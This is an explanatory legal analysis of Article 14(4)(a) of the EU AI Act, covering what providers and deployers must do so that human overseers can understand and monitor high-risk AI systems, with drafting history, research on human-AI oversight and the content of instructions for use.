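# Understanding and monitoring high-risk AI systems under Article 14(4)(a) of the EU AI Act

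## What does Article 14(4)(a) require, and of whom?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act bans a small number of uses, sets transparency duties for some others, leaves low-risk systems unregulated, and applies its strictest product requirements to high-risk AI systems. Article 14 covers human oversight of those high-risk systems. Article 14(4)(a) requires that a high-risk system be supplied to its user in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand what it can and cannot do, monitor its operation, and detect and address faults.

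A system can become high-risk in two ways. Annex III covers stand-alone systems by area of use. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the eight areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, border control and the courts. Examples include software that ranks job applicants and a model that a bank uses to score a person's creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU product safety law, such as software in a medical device that marks suspected tumours on a scan.

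The company that makes the scan-reading software is its provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a provider as a person or body that develops a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The hospital that uses the software under its own authority is the deployer. The overseer is the radiologist, or whoever else the hospital assigns to watch the software. One organisation can be both provider and deployer, because "putting into service" includes supply for the provider's own use. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use therefore has both sets of duties. The Act applies to providers anywhere that sell into the Union, and to providers and deployers abroad if their system's output is used in the Union.

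### The wording of point (a)

The opening sentence of Article 14(4) applies to all five of its points. In the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text as at 27 July 2026, the system "shall be provided to the deployer in such a way that" its overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do what the points list. The four points after (a) concern staying aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely on an automated output too readily), interpreting outputs correctly, deciding to override an output or not to use the system, and halting the system with a stop button or something similar.

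Point (a) contains three requirements. The first is that the overseer must be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system. The overseer therefore has to understand what the system can and cannot do, which is different from understanding how its model works internally. The Act does not define "properly", and how deep the understanding must go is open to argument.

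The overseer must also "be able to duly monitor" the system's operation. A manual and a day's training could in principle provide enough understanding, but monitoring also requires information while the system runs, because Article 14(1) ties oversight to the whole period in which the system is in use. That information could come from a screen, a log, a monthly figure or just the outputs themselves.

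The remaining words give the monitoring a purpose, "including in view of detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". A radiologist who notices that the software has begun to miss tumours cannot address the fault if they cannot switch the software off, set its results aside or report the problem to anyone. To make addressing faults possible, point (a) depends on other points of Article 14(4), which provide the power to override the system and to stop it.

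Article 3, which lists the Act's definitions, does not define "anomalies", "dysfunctions" or "unexpected performance". On an ordinary reading, an anomaly is something odd in a case or a series of cases, such as a scan that comes back with forty marks on it. A dysfunction is a failure of part of the system, such as when no results arrive for images from one scanner. Performance is unexpected when the system runs normally but makes more mistakes, or different ones, than its users had reason to expect.

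The Act's definitions partly clarify "unexpected performance". "Performance" means a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and the intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its materials, including the instructions for use that Article 13 requires it to supply. The provider therefore largely determines what performance an overseer should expect. If it states the purpose vaguely and gives no error rates, the overseer has little to compare the system with.

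### The provider's part

Article 14(4) requires the provider to build and deliver a system that a suitable person could understand and monitor, and Article 16, the list of provider obligations, makes the provider responsible for doing so. Article 14(4) does not order the overseer to understand or notice anything. In a book chapter that Universiteit Leiden (2026) summarises, Melanie Fink likewise reads Article 14 as requiring providers to build the conditions for effective oversight into their systems. Fink groups the Act's requirements by whether they concern the overseer's authority, the overseer's comprehension of the system, or the environment in which the overseer works. Point (a) belongs mostly under comprehension.

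The provider's duty is to enable oversight, so a missed fault is not in itself a breach by the provider. If the software displayed a clear rise in missed tumours and the radiologist never looked, the provider may well have done all that point (a) requires. The provider is in a much weaker position if the software showed nothing from which a competent radiologist could have noticed the problem and the provider had offered no other means of finding it. Article 14(1) also requires oversight to be effective, a standard that *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) emphasises, so a provider could hardly defend a display that nobody can use in practice. Article 14 does not settle how far the provider must go beyond supplying a display that people could use well towards ensuring that they do.

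Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist" after the provider has applied the other requirements of the same section. Those requirements include risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. Human oversight therefore addresses the risks that remain. The maker of the scan-reading software must still make it accurate, and cannot excuse inadequate testing by saying that a radiologist will check the results. The overseer's job is hard partly because many of the remaining faults will be ones that the provider's own tests missed.

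The aim extends to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. If the provider can foresee that hospitals will use software meant for adults' scans on children's scans, it must consider this when deciding what an overseer needs to know and see.

How much the provider must do varies with the case. Article 14(3) requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and paragraph 4 adds "as appropriate and proportionate". A tool that sorts applications for a recruiter who will read them all calls for less monitoring than a tool that rejects applicants before anyone has read their applications. Proportionality can therefore increase what the provider must do as well as reduce it. Point (a) sets no minimum share of faults that an overseer must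 be able to catch, no reporting interval, and no limit on how many cases one person may watch.

The legislature chose not to write a fixed requirement into point (a), although it did so in Article 14(5) for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. There, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Union or national law can lift that rule for police, migration, border and asylum uses where the rule is considered disproportionate.

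Article 14(3) also lets the provider divide oversight measures between itself and the deployer. The provider builds some into the system "when technically feasible", such as an on-screen warning that an image is too blurred to read reliably. It identifies others for the deployer to carry out, such as a monthly check in which a second radiologist rereads a sample of scans. In both cases the provider must work out the measure before the system goes on sale. Article 14(3) permits "either one or both" types, but it is hard to read this as letting the provider leave everything to the hospital, because Article 14(1) requires the provider to design every high-risk system for oversight, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools".

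A provider often depends on another company for the information it needs to tell a hospital or a bank what its product's limits are. It may have built the product on that company's model, or have turned that company's general tool into a high-risk system and so become the provider itself. In the second case, the 2026 amendments to Article 25 require the original provider to inform the new one about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it targeted technical access for testing, unless the original provider had clearly specified that its system was not to become a high-risk one. Suppliers of models and components must also agree in writing what information and access they will give, except for those who offer components other than general-purpose AI models to the public under a free and open-source licence.

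### The deployer's part

The provider supplies the means of oversight, and the deployer assigns people to carry it out. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the measures the provider has indicated.

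This requirement is stricter than the Act's general rule on AI literacy. Since July 2026, Article 4 has required providers and deployers only to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, and they do not have to guarantee any specific level. Article 26(2) did not change. A hospital therefore does not have to guarantee that its receptionists know a certain amount about AI, but the radiologist who oversees its scan-reading software must be competent to do so.

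*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives reason to question this division, which it describes as design for the provider and organisation for the deployer. It compares the division with psychological research on why people over-rely on machines. Some causes lie in the system's design, but others are individual, motivational, organisational or contextual, and the deployer controls those. Yet only the provider has a duty to make overseers aware of the bias. Much of this argument also applies to point (a). A good monitoring screen is of little use to a radiologist whose shift leaves no time to open it, and only the hospital can change the shift. "Necessary support" in Article 26(2) is broad enough to cover time, though the paragraph does not mention it.

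*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also identifies a weakness in the deployer's obligations. It argues that the deployer's only explicit oversight obligation is to assign competent people. Deployers must also follow the instructions for use, but this general obligation, the paper argues, may not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. If that is right, no one might have an enforceable duty to implement a measure that the provider leaves to the deployer under Article 14(3).

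The worry seems overstated for simple measures. Article 26(1) obliges deployers to take technical and organisational steps to ensure they use the system according to its instructions, and Article 26(3) presupposes that they will implement the provider's oversight measures. A monthly reread of fifty scans looks binding enough if the instructions set it out plainly. But the hospital could satisfy an instruction to "establish appropriate monitoring" with almost anything, and a provider that relied on such an instruction would have trouble showing that it had identified a measure at all.

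### Dates and exceptions

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and did not change the wording of Article 14. The article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products under Annex I.

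The reasons given in the recitals are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The standards matter because a provider that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirement, once the standard's reference has been published in the Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had come out, on quality management. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) only help a company decide whether its system is high-risk. Article 96 also requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 14.

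Many systems already in use will stay outside the duty for longer, some perhaps permanently. Under Article 111(2), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act's high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The recitals apply this to the type and model, not to each copy. A company that lawfully sells its first licence for an applicant-ranking tool in November 2027 can therefore still sell the tool in 2029 without meeting Article 14, as long as the design stays the same. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

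Article 14 also does not apply directly to machinery, which the Omnibus moved into Section B of Annex I. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Toys, lifts and medical devices remain under the high-risk regime, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

For those remaining products, a new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15, potentially including Article 14, where the product's own safety legislation gives equivalent or higher protection and the limit does not reduce the overall level of protection. The Commission must do this by 2 August 2027 through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block. It could therefore narrow the scan-reading software maker's duty under point (a) in favour of medical device law. The power does not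 cover systems that are high-risk only because of Annex III, such as the applicant-ranking tool. It also does not cover Article 26, so the hospital would still have to appoint a competent overseer.

### Fines

Article 99(4) sets the same maximum fine for providers that breach their obligations under Article 16 and deployers that breach theirs under Article 26. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, which carries the amended text, gives the maximum as €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for a system that its deployers had no means of monitoring.

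For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million risks at most €600,000. The Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, are for prohibited practices rather than oversight failures.

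National authorities will do most of the enforcing. The main exception is a system built on a general-purpose model that the system's provider, or another company in the same group, also developed. The Commission's AI Office usually enforces the rules for these systems. It can impose fines up to the same ceilings and add periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies.

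Whoever sets the fine must weigh, among other things, the gravity of the breach, the number of people affected, whether it was intentional or negligent, and how far the company was responsible in view of the technical and organisational measures it had taken. After a failure that nobody noticed, the provider and deployer are likely to dispute that last factor, with the provider arguing that the overseer did not look and the deployer arguing that the screen showed no sign of the failure. A public deployer may have less at stake, because each Member State decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a public hospital could be fined in one country but not in another for the same lapse.

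## What counts as understanding a system well enough to oversee it?

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it wanted overseers to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of a high-risk system. The Council and the European Parliament each rewrote the phrase, and the negotiators settled on "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". This is a lower standard, but how much lower depends on what an overseer needs the understanding for.

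### From "fully" to "properly"

Before the last round of negotiations, the presidency of the Council of the European Union set the competing versions side by side in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). In the table below, "faults" stands for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", a phrase all the versions share.

| Text | Adverb | What the overseer must understand | Why the overseer monitors |
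| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | "fully" | "the capacities and limitations" | so that signs of faults "can be detected and addressed as soon as possible" |
| Council position, December 2022 | none | "the capacities and limitations" | the same |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | "sufficiently" | "the relevant capacities and limitations" | the same |
| Final Act, 2024 | "properly" | "the relevant capacities and limitations" | "including in view of detecting and addressing" faults |

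Nobody fully understands a large neural network, including the people who trained it. Under the Commission's proposed wording, "fully understand", a strict authority could have barred such models from high-risk uses, or a lenient one could have ignored the word "fully".

In January 2022 the French presidency circulated a compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which deleted "fully" before "understand". According to the covering note, the changes to Article 14(4) were meant to make clear that the technical requirements fall on the provider and to ensure "that they are not too excessive". The same draft added "proportionate" to the opening sentence. The note leaves little doubt that the presidency wanted to ease the requirement, but "understand" without an adverb is vague, and one could argue that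 a person who half understands a system does not understand it.

Parliament chose "sufficiently", so the overseer must understand enough to do the monitoring that the rest of the sentence describes. Parliament also added "relevant" (Amendment 318 in the list published in the EU's legal database) and wanted overseers to "be aware of" the capacities and limitations as well as understand them. "Relevant" limits what an overseer must learn, but not how well they must learn it. A radiologist has to know that scan-reading software often misses small tumours in dense tissue, but not that it cannot export reports in an old file format.

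The provider is the first to decide which limitations are relevant, because it writes the instructions for use. Suppose it leaves out poor results on one model of scanner because it believes no hospital still owns one. A hospital that still owns one will not learn of the problem from the instructions. An authority could later find that the limitation was relevant, since nothing in point (a) makes the provider's opinion final.

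"Properly" can mean correctly, or it can mean as well as the job requires. An overseer who wrongly believes that the software works on children's scans does not understand it correctly, however long they have studied the manual. The second sense is close to Parliament's "sufficiently". The final text therefore rules out requiring complete understanding and accepting any understanding at all, but it leaves a wide range of possible standards in between.

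The last column of the table may matter more in practice than the adverb. The three earlier texts described a result, that overseers could detect and address faults "as soon as possible". The final text makes this a purpose and drops "as soon as possible". A provider whose customers took three months to notice a fault has an easier defence under the final text than it would have had under the Commission's. That defence is still incomplete, because Article 14(1) requires effective oversight while the system is in use, and three months is a long time for a system that makes decisions about thousands of people a day.

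This history would not be decisive in court, because the EU's Court of Justice interprets legislation mainly by its wording, context and aims, and uses drafting history as supporting evidence. The history supports the view that "properly" means less than "fully", but it is little evidence of how much less.

### Three kinds of fault

An overseer needs to understand the system well enough to recognise "anomalies", "dysfunctions" and "unexpected performance". The Act does not define these terms, and neither do the 2026 amendments to its definitions, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. On their ordinary meanings, recognising each one requires different knowledge, because the overseer compares the system with something different in each case.

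To notice an anomaly, the overseer has to know how the system normally behaves. If a bank's credit model gives thirty applicants in a row the same score, only someone who knows the usual spread of scores will think to check why. The cause may be harmless, for example if one employer hired all thirty as new graduates on the same terms.

An overseer identifies a dysfunction by comparing how the system is working with how it was designed to work. Suppose the link to the bank's income records breaks and the model treats each applicant's income as zero. An overseer can identify this dysfunction without knowing whether any decision was wrong, but must know that the model uses income and where the figure comes from.

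To recognise unexpected performance, the overseer needs the provider's performance figures and the ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each case. If the provider stated that 3% of approved applicants would default within a year, and 7% of the bank's self-employed customers do, the model is performing unexpectedly. However, the overseer has to wait a year for the ground truth.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines performance only in terms of the system's intended purpose, so a sudden improvement can also be unexpected performance. For example, if a tool that ranks job applicants begins to match the recruiters' choices almost every time, someone may have started feeding it the recruiters' notes.

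One cause can produce all three. The broken income link is a dysfunction, the run of identical low scores that follows is an anomaly, and the rise in wrongly refused loans is unexpected performance. The terms are therefore better for classifying what an overseer can observe than for classifying causes. An overseer who can observe only one of the three will find some faults late.

None of the three terms requires harm to have occurred, so point (a) covers the broken link as soon as it breaks, even before the bank has refused anyone. By contrast, the Act counts an incident or malfunction as a "serious incident", which providers must report to the authorities, only if it leads to a listed kind of harm, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

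### Knowing the mechanism or knowing the failures

Point (a) could require knowing how a system works or knowing how often and where it fails, and lawyers can find support in the Act for either reading. For example, one radiologist might know how scan-reading software turns an image into marks. Another might know nothing about that, but know that the software misses one tumour in twelve, mostly small ones in dense tissue.

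The best textual argument that overseers need to understand a system's mechanism comes from Recital 72, in the Act's explanatory preamble. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) quotes the recital's statement that deployers should be able "to understand how the AI system works". The recital then mentions the system's strengths and limitations separately. If knowing those were enough, the words about how the system works would add nothing.

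There is also a practical argument for knowing something about how a system works. A list of known failures cannot include the unknown ones, and point (a) expressly covers unexpected performance. Schnurr cites the computer scientists Doshi-Velez and Kim, who trace the need for interpretability to problems that cannot be fully specified. When developers cannot test every possible input, a person with some knowledge of the system's workings may spot a failure that the tests missed.

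But a recital cannot create a duty by itself, and Recital 72 explains Article 13, on transparency, rather than Article 14. Its drafting history also weakens it. In 2023 Parliament tried to add the idea to Article 13, so that users would understand a system "by generally knowing how the AI system works and what data it processes". The Council's presidency proposed deleting that passage and moving most of it to the preamble, and the final Article 13 does not contain it. The phrase in Recital 72 appears to be what remained of Parliament's unsuccessful proposal. Even that proposal asked only for general knowledge, and Parliament's version of Article 14(4)(a) did not mention how the system works.

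The case for knowledge of failures rests on the wording of point (a), which in all four versions requires the overseer to understand the system's "capacities and limitations". Article 13 uses nearly the same words for what the instructions for use must describe, including the level of accuracy and the circumstances that may affect it. Those instructions are the Act's main way of informing deployers, so it would be odd if point (a) required an understanding that they did not have to supply. The Act also allows opaque models in high-risk uses. If overseers had to trace how the system gets from input to output, many of those models would be unlawful, and no article says that they are.

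Schnurr reaches a similar view of Article 13, arguing that information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations can generally satisfy the duty to make outputs interpretable. Only an analysis of a particular risk area, Schnurr argues, could show that the area needs simpler models or post-hoc explanations. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, with support or input from members that included Amazon and Microsoft. Such companies benefit from a less demanding reading, but their involvement doesn't determine whether the argument from the text is correct.

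The same paper also suggests a way to combine the two kinds of knowledge. It separates a broad sense of interpretability, which covers how a system works in general, from a narrow sense, which covers why the system produced a particular output. The broad sense includes the type of model, how the developer trained it and how it fits into the larger product, but not raw technical detail. Schnurr points out that the billions of numbers inside a language model specify it completely, but reading them would help an overseer very little.

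Point (a) is best read as requiring an overseer to know the listed failures and enough about how the system generally works to suspect unlisted ones. A radiologist who knows that the software was trained on scans from two manufacturers' machines has reason to check its results on a third manufacturer's machine, even if the instructions never mention it. The radiologist does not need to trace how the software produced any particular mark. Insofar as the Act requires overseers to understand individual outputs, it does so in point (c), which covers interpreting them correctly.

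### Epistemic access

Researchers who study oversight use the term "epistemic access" for what an overseer has to know. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) defines an effective overseer as someone who has epistemic access, the causal power to change what happens, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the overseer's knowledge must cover the system, its current state, the interventions open to the overseer, and their consequences.

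Point (a) plainly covers understanding the system and, through monitoring, its state. It does not mention the consequences of intervening, but an overseer needs to know them to "address" a fault responsibly. For example, if a bank employee switches off a credit model, the waiting applications might go to human staff, sit in a queue, or be refused automatically. An overseer who doesn't know which will happen may leave a faulty model running because stopping it seems riskier.

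How much an overseer needs to know varies. Sterz and colleagues hold that the same oversight can be effective in one context but not in another, which fits the Act's phrase "as appropriate and proportionate". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person relies on the system exactly when that is warranted, to the point where the two together outperform either alone. Point (a) refers to "detecting and addressing" faults, so it aims at error detection. A provider would not breach it merely because a radiologist using the software does no better than the software alone.

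The knowledge can also be divided among several people. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital where software looks for bleeding on head scans, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and clinical safety officers watch for drift. The radiologist has to recognise a missed bleed. The safety officers may be unable to read a scan, but they need to know the expected error rates and how much those normally vary. Article 14(4) permits this division because it refers to "natural persons" in the plural. However, a fault can go unnoticed if each group assumes the other would catch it. For example, a slow rise in missed bleeds could be too small for the radiologist to notice in a week's audits, and officers who count only the scans that the software flagged would not see it.

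An overseer can also understand a system and still fail to use that knowledge. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) identifies fatigue as a threat to self-control. A radiologist who can list the software's weaknesses when rested may fail to account for them at the end of a night shift. That failure would not show that the provider had explained the system badly.

An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that people's sense of what they know depends partly on what they can do. Participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured how knowledgeable participants felt, not what they knew, so it cannot show that powerless overseers understand less. But if a provider asks users whether they feel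 well informed, they could answer no because the system lacks a stop button, and the provider could rewrite the manual instead of adding one.

The same paper recommends that interfaces prioritise epistemic access and the overseer's power to affect the result when oversight is meant to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes. Both may matter less when oversight is mainly meant to improve performance. Article 14(2) makes preventing harm the aim of oversight, so the more demanding recommendation applies to high-risk systems.

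### Can people learn where a system fails?

If point (a) mainly requires knowledge of a system's failures, people must be able to learn what those failures are. The best-known experiments on this predate current AI models and mostly used simple systems, but they remain useful because they mainly tested how people learn.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to judge objects on a simulated production line with the help of an AI system. For each object, a worker could accept the system's recommendation or do the work without it. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and doing the work earned nothing. If the system is right 80% of the time, a worker who accepts all of its recommendations on 100 objects gains 80 × 4 = 320 cents and loses 20 × 16 = 320 cents, so the worker can make money only by learning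 which recommendations to refuse.

The researchers varied the error boundary, their term for the line between the cases the system gets right and those it gets wrong. Simple boundaries could be described with one or two features of an object, such as its colour and shape, while others needed a longer rule. The researchers also varied how consistently the system failed within the region where it made errors. Workers performed better when the boundary was simple and the failures were consistent, and worse when the objects had more features to keep track of.

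Two systems with the same accuracy can therefore differ in how easily a person can oversee them. A scan reader that misses 8% of tumours, nearly all of them under five millimetres, is easier to oversee than one that misses 8% scattered across every size and type. A provider could justify choosing the more predictable system even if it were slightly less accurate, since Article 14(1) requires providers to design for oversight. However, a system's errors were easier to learn on the production line than they would be in most workplaces, because workers saw the result of each decision at once. A radiologist may learn of a missed tumour a year later or never.

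What people have learned can also go out of date. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, also from 2019, Bansal and colleagues showed that a more accurate version of a system can make the people who use it perform worse, because it fails in places where they had come to trust it. They measured how well an update preserves that trust with a simple fraction:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

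Suppose the old version of a system is right on 80 cases out of 100 and the new version on 86. If the new version still gets 72 of the original 80 right, its compatibility is 72 ÷ 80, or 0.9. It has corrected 14 old errors and introduced 8 new ones. An overseer who hears only that accuracy has risen by six points will go on trusting the system in those eight cases. On data about reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates, and that penalising new errors during training improved compatibility. For point (a), this means that an update can leave an overseer without a proper understanding of the system, even if they remember everything they learned about the old version.

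Those workers had to discover the failures by trial and error. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested whether people can be told about such failures instead. They gave participants short descriptions of how well a system performed on particular groups of cases. Each of the 225 participants either spotted fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. The descriptions could raise the combined accuracy of person and system, both because people recognised more of the system's failures and because they followed it more often where it was reliable. This is good evidence that written descriptions of a system's limitations are useful. But someone must first find the groups of cases on which the system fails, and a provider's list will be less complete than an experimenter's.

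*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) goes further, with a method that searches past decisions for groups of cases in which people trusted a system too much or too little. A language model describes each group. People then practise on examples from each group and get feedback, a stage the researchers call onboarding. The tasks included finding traffic lights in blurry road images and answering multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help.

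All participants first saw a card that described the system, its training and its performance on broad categories, much as instructions for use might. Onboarding raised accuracy on the traffic lights by about 5% compared with the card alone, and did not slow people down. It did not help significantly with the questions, perhaps because the chatbot's explanations already gave people clues about when to trust it. When people received no training and only saw advice on whether to trust the system in each case, they became slower and less accurate.

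For a provider, the comparison with the card matters most. Supervised practice on real failures produced a modest gain over a card with correct performance figures, in one of the two tasks. All these experiments dealt with whether to accept individual outputs, which is only part of what point (a) covers. A person who has learned when to distrust a system may still fail to notice that it has changed.

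### Does the weaker literacy rule lower the standard?

Before July 2026, Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they need only support the development of AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. A provider might argue that the legislature has accepted that some people who work with AI will know little about it, and that point (a) should be interpreted accordingly.

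The wording does not support the argument, because the new sentence begins "This obligation does not require" and so limits only Article 4. Article 14 does not refer to Article 4. In 2023 Parliament proposed that Article 14(1) require everyone in charge of oversight to have a sufficient level of AI literacy, as described in Parliament's proposed literacy article. Had the negotiators accepted that amendment, weakening the literacy article could have weakened the standard for overseers too.

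Article 4 and point (a) also concern different knowledge. A course in AI literacy can teach radiologists that models sometimes fail on unfamiliar data, but not that the product they use misses small tumours in dense tissue. The people in the experiments improved by learning where one specific system failed. If anything, the change to Article 4 increases the provider's work under point (a), because a provider can no longer assume that its customers' staff have any general AI literacy before they read the instructions.

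The change is more likely to matter for people who use a system without being its overseers. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose competent people only for the oversight role. A hospital could appoint one well-trained radiologist as overseer while forty colleagues read scans with the software every day. Those colleagues would see most of the scans the software gets wrong, but the Act's only general rule about what they know is Article 4.

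## What must the instructions for use tell the overseer?

Overseers learn where a system fails mainly from the provider's instructions for use. EU product safety law already relies on such instructions for other products, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes. For high-risk AI systems, Article 13(2) requires the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and Article 13(3) sets out their minimum content.

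### The list in Article 13(3)

The table below follows the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13*. The last column uses the example of an invented tool that reads CVs, ranks job applicants and shortlists the top fifth. The overseer is a recruiter at the hiring company.

| Point | What the provider must state | What the recruiter can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | Its identity and contact details | Report a suspected fault |
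| (b)(i) | The intended purpose | Object when a colleague uses a tool for graduate hiring to fill a management post |
| (b)(ii) | Tested and expected accuracy, with its metrics; robustness and cybersecurity; circumstances that may affect any of these | Compare results with an expected figure, and check more closely when one of the circumstances arises |
| (b)(iii) | Known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Watch for low rankings after career breaks, which could disadvantage mothers |
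| (b)(iv) | Where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output | Find out whether the tool can show which parts of a CV lowered a score |
| (b)(v) | When appropriate, performance for particular people or groups | Recheck rejected applicants from groups for which the tool does worse |
| (b)(vi) | When appropriate, input specifications or other relevant information about the training and test data | Keep out CVs in languages that the tool does not support |
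| (b)(vii) | Where applicable, information for interpreting the output | Avoid reading a score of 80 as an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| (c) | Changes that the provider had already planned at the first conformity assessment | Distinguish a planned change in the rankings from a fault |
| (d) | The human oversight measures under Article 14 | Carry out the checks that the provider has assigned to the deployer |
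| (e) | Hardware needs, expected lifetime and maintenance, including updates | Suspect an overdue update when results look odd |
| (f) | Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs | Reconstruct what the tool did with one person's application |

The overseer needs the provider's contact details to report faults that only the provider can repair. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends in its non-binding guide to Article 13 that providers set up a channel for recording and tracking such reports. In one of its examples, which involves an insulin pump, an alarm alerts a doctor that a patient's next dose is unusual. The doctor reports this to the provider while deciding on medical grounds what to do about the dose.

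The European Commission's *Article 15* repeats the duty in point (b)(ii) to declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics, and the choice of metric matters. Suppose 60 of 400 applicants are well qualified. A tool that rejected everyone would be right about the other 340, so its provider could truthfully declare an accuracy of 85%. Its sensitivity, the share of well-qualified applicants it finds, would be zero. The European Commission's *Recital 74* urges providers to avoid misleading statements about performance, and the words "correct and clear" in Article 13(2) give an authority a firmer basis for objecting to that 85%. Even a well-chosen figure comes from the provider's own tests and may not hold at a particular employer.

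Several items, including performance for particular groups, apply only "where applicable" or "when appropriate". A provider could reasonably leave out group results for software that inspects railway track, but it would struggle to justify leaving them out for a tool that ranks people. The word "or" in the item on data gives the provider more freedom. A provider could describe which CVs the tool accepts and disclose little about the CVs used to train it.

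Point (c) covers only changes planned at the outset, though an overseer might want to know about others too. AESIA reads it as requiring providers to keep deployers informed of the changes they make and how these affect accuracy. Doing so is sensible, but the wording doesn't clearly support that reading, and an unplanned update fits better under the maintenance information in point (e).

Under *Recital 72*, providers should also include examples of limitations and of intended and precluded uses where appropriate, take account of the "foreseeable knowledge of the target deployers", and write the instructions in a language those deployers easily understand, as determined by the Member State. The recital includes the deployer's own actions among the circumstances that can lead to risks. For example, a recruiter who rewrites the job description after half the applications have arrived may change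 the ranking without realising it. The instructions should warn of this if the provider could have foreseen it.

### What only the authorities receive

The provider must also prepare technical documentation, which goes to authorities, not overseers. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its contents. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide, notes that this documentation overlaps heavily with the instructions for use but has a different audience, so the provider has to consider what deployers know before drafting the instructions.

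An overseer would be interested in some of the material that Annex IV reserves for authorities, such as the dated and signed test reports, the provider's design trade-offs, and the reasons the chosen performance metrics suit the system. A recruiter who receives only an accuracy figure cannot tell whether the provider tested the tool on 200 applications or 20,000 unless the provider chooses to say.

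The documents also differ on group results. Annex IV requires the degrees of accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends deployers to use the system. It does not repeat the words "when appropriate", although the whole annex applies only "as applicable to the relevant AI system". A provider might therefore record in its technical file that the tool finds a smaller share of well-qualified applicants over 55 than of younger ones, but leave this out of the instructions. The recruiter would then have no particular reason to recheck older applicants.

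That would be risky for the provider, because the technical documentation must contain a copy of the instructions, so an authority can compare what the provider knew with what it told its customers. But nobody outside the provider is likely to notice the difference until an authority checks.

### A vague limitation and a usable one

Suppose the applicant-ranking tool has trouble with CVs laid out in two columns, because it often fails to match jobs with their dates. The provider could describe the problem like this:

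> The tool finds 90% of well-qualified applicants. Accuracy may vary with the format and quality of the CV.

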